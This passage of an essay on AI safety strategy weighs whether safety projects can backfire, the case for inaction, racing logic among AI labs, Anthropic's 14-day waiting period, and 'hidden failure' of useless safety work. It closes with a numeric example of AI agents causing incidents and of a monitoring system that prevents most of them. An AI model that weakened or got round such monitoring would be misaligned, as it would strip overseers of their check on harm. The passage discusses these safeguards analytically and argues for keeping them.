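DiGiovanni goes further than Karnofsky, doubting that people can weigh the ways a project might backfire against its benefits precisely enough to say whether its expected value is positive or negative without making an arbitrary choice. Even a project that avoids all the known dangers may have others that nobody has thought of. On this view, Karnofsky's 51% would itself be an arbitrary choice, since nothing in the evidence favours it over 49%.

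This is a serious problem for the expected-value model, which needs a probability and a size for every outcome. The problem is hardest to resolve for projects meant to influence the distant future through politics. It matters less where researchers can measure an effect soon, as they did with teams of AI agents. A company deciding whether to put one agent in charge of safety can test whether its agents behave better as a result without predicting the distant future, although it can't be sure that better-behaved agents will lead to a better world.

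Doing nothing also has an uncertain sign, so such doubts don't show that it is safer. Karnofsky points out that if we judge handing out malaria bed nets by its effects on all future generations, the odds that it does good are also close to even. The same is true of quitting AI safety for another job, or of leaving the money in the bank. If unforeseeable effects count equally against every option, they give us no reason to prefer inaction.

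Inaction can also do foreseeable harm. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggests how Anthropic might reason. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance when somebody else does, then Anthropic would lower the chance of success by stopping alone. The logic is sound if the numbers are right. But every company can make the same argument about itself, and if they all believe it, they will all race, even if each would prefer that everyone slowed down.

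Another response is to favour projects whose main benefits are close enough to observe. Karnofsky suggests that people who want to be confident of doing good should perhaps work on farm animal welfare or global poverty instead. They would accept a smaller possible benefit to be more confident about whether the effects they can see are good or bad.

### Trying less hard

According to a 2026 argument, people who push themselves very hard towards a goal should, other things being equal, try less hard if they don't know whether their work does good or harm. Such uncertainty requires careful and honest thought, but people who push themselves this hard tend to interpret evidence in the goal's favour and have less time to question it. The argument applies most strongly to people who want to improve the long-term future, because they get less clear feedback about whether their work is helping than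 someone who distributes medicine.

The warning is sensible, but it includes no measurements of how much hard work distorts people's judgement. Its author doesn't claim to know how strong the effect is, and allows that there may be better arguments for trying even harder. One reader pointed out that checking whether a project is harmful also takes effort, so the advice might be to push less hard in a direction chosen in advance. A team could follow that version without working fewer hours, for example by paying an outside critic to look for ways its project might backfire.

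Checking also helps find wasted work. Brinkman's post describes "hidden failure", in which a project has funding, users and citations but does nothing to reduce the risk. A company that sells a useless product usually loses its customers, but a safety project can continue for years because nobody can see that it is useless. McCord made a similar complaint about crime prevention programmes that relied on their clients' gratitude.

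### When waste is the worse mistake

Most discussion of AI projects that backfire treats a useless project as the acceptable kind of failure, which is reasonable if there is plenty of time and somebody else can try again. It is much less reasonable if Christiano is right about the next 6 to 12 months, or if the AI Futures Project is right that AI will probably replace the best human AI researchers during 2027. A useless six-month project uses a tenth of researchers' time if they have five years to solve a problem, but half of it if they have one year.

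Häggström, a critic of Anthropic's plans, argues that a step in the right direction can be almost worthless. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the race to superintelligence to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and a 14-day waiting period to slowing down to 85. If the driver needs to stop, 85 is hardly safer than 90. Amodei, however, considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

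Even on Häggström's view, the 14-day waiting period does no harm unless it makes a larger slowdown less likely. Lifland is more positive about it, partly because it lets a company practise a method that could later slow AI down much more. The period could therefore be a first step towards a longer wait or a substitute for one. We could begin to tell which by watching whether Anthropic lengthens it or cites it to oppose stricter rules.

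A useless safeguard can do more damage than a harmful one if it replaces something that works. Suppose a company's AI agents would cause 100 serious incidents a year with no safeguard, and its monitoring system prevents 60 of them, leaving 40. If the company replaces that system with a useless one, incidents rise to 100. If it keeps the system and adds a measure that makes incidents 10% more common, they rise only to 44. The company would be far better off with the second change, even though trials against no safeguard would show that the first measure is useless and the second harmful. A company that is unsure about a new safeguard should therefore keep the old one running until it has compared the two.
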